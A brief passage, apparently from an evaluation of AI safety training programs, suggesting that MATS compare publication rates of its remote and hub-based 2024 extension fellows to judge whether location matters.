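MATS may already have some of the data for a fairer comparison. In 2024 its four-month extension had 36 fellows in London, Berkeley and remote locations, who had all gone through the same selection. MATS reports that 75% of them published their results, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. It could report that figure separately for the remote fellows, which would allow a comparison that holds ability and earlier training roughly constant. The remote fellows may still have differed from those who stayed in a hub, and with so few people only a large gap would be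 informative.
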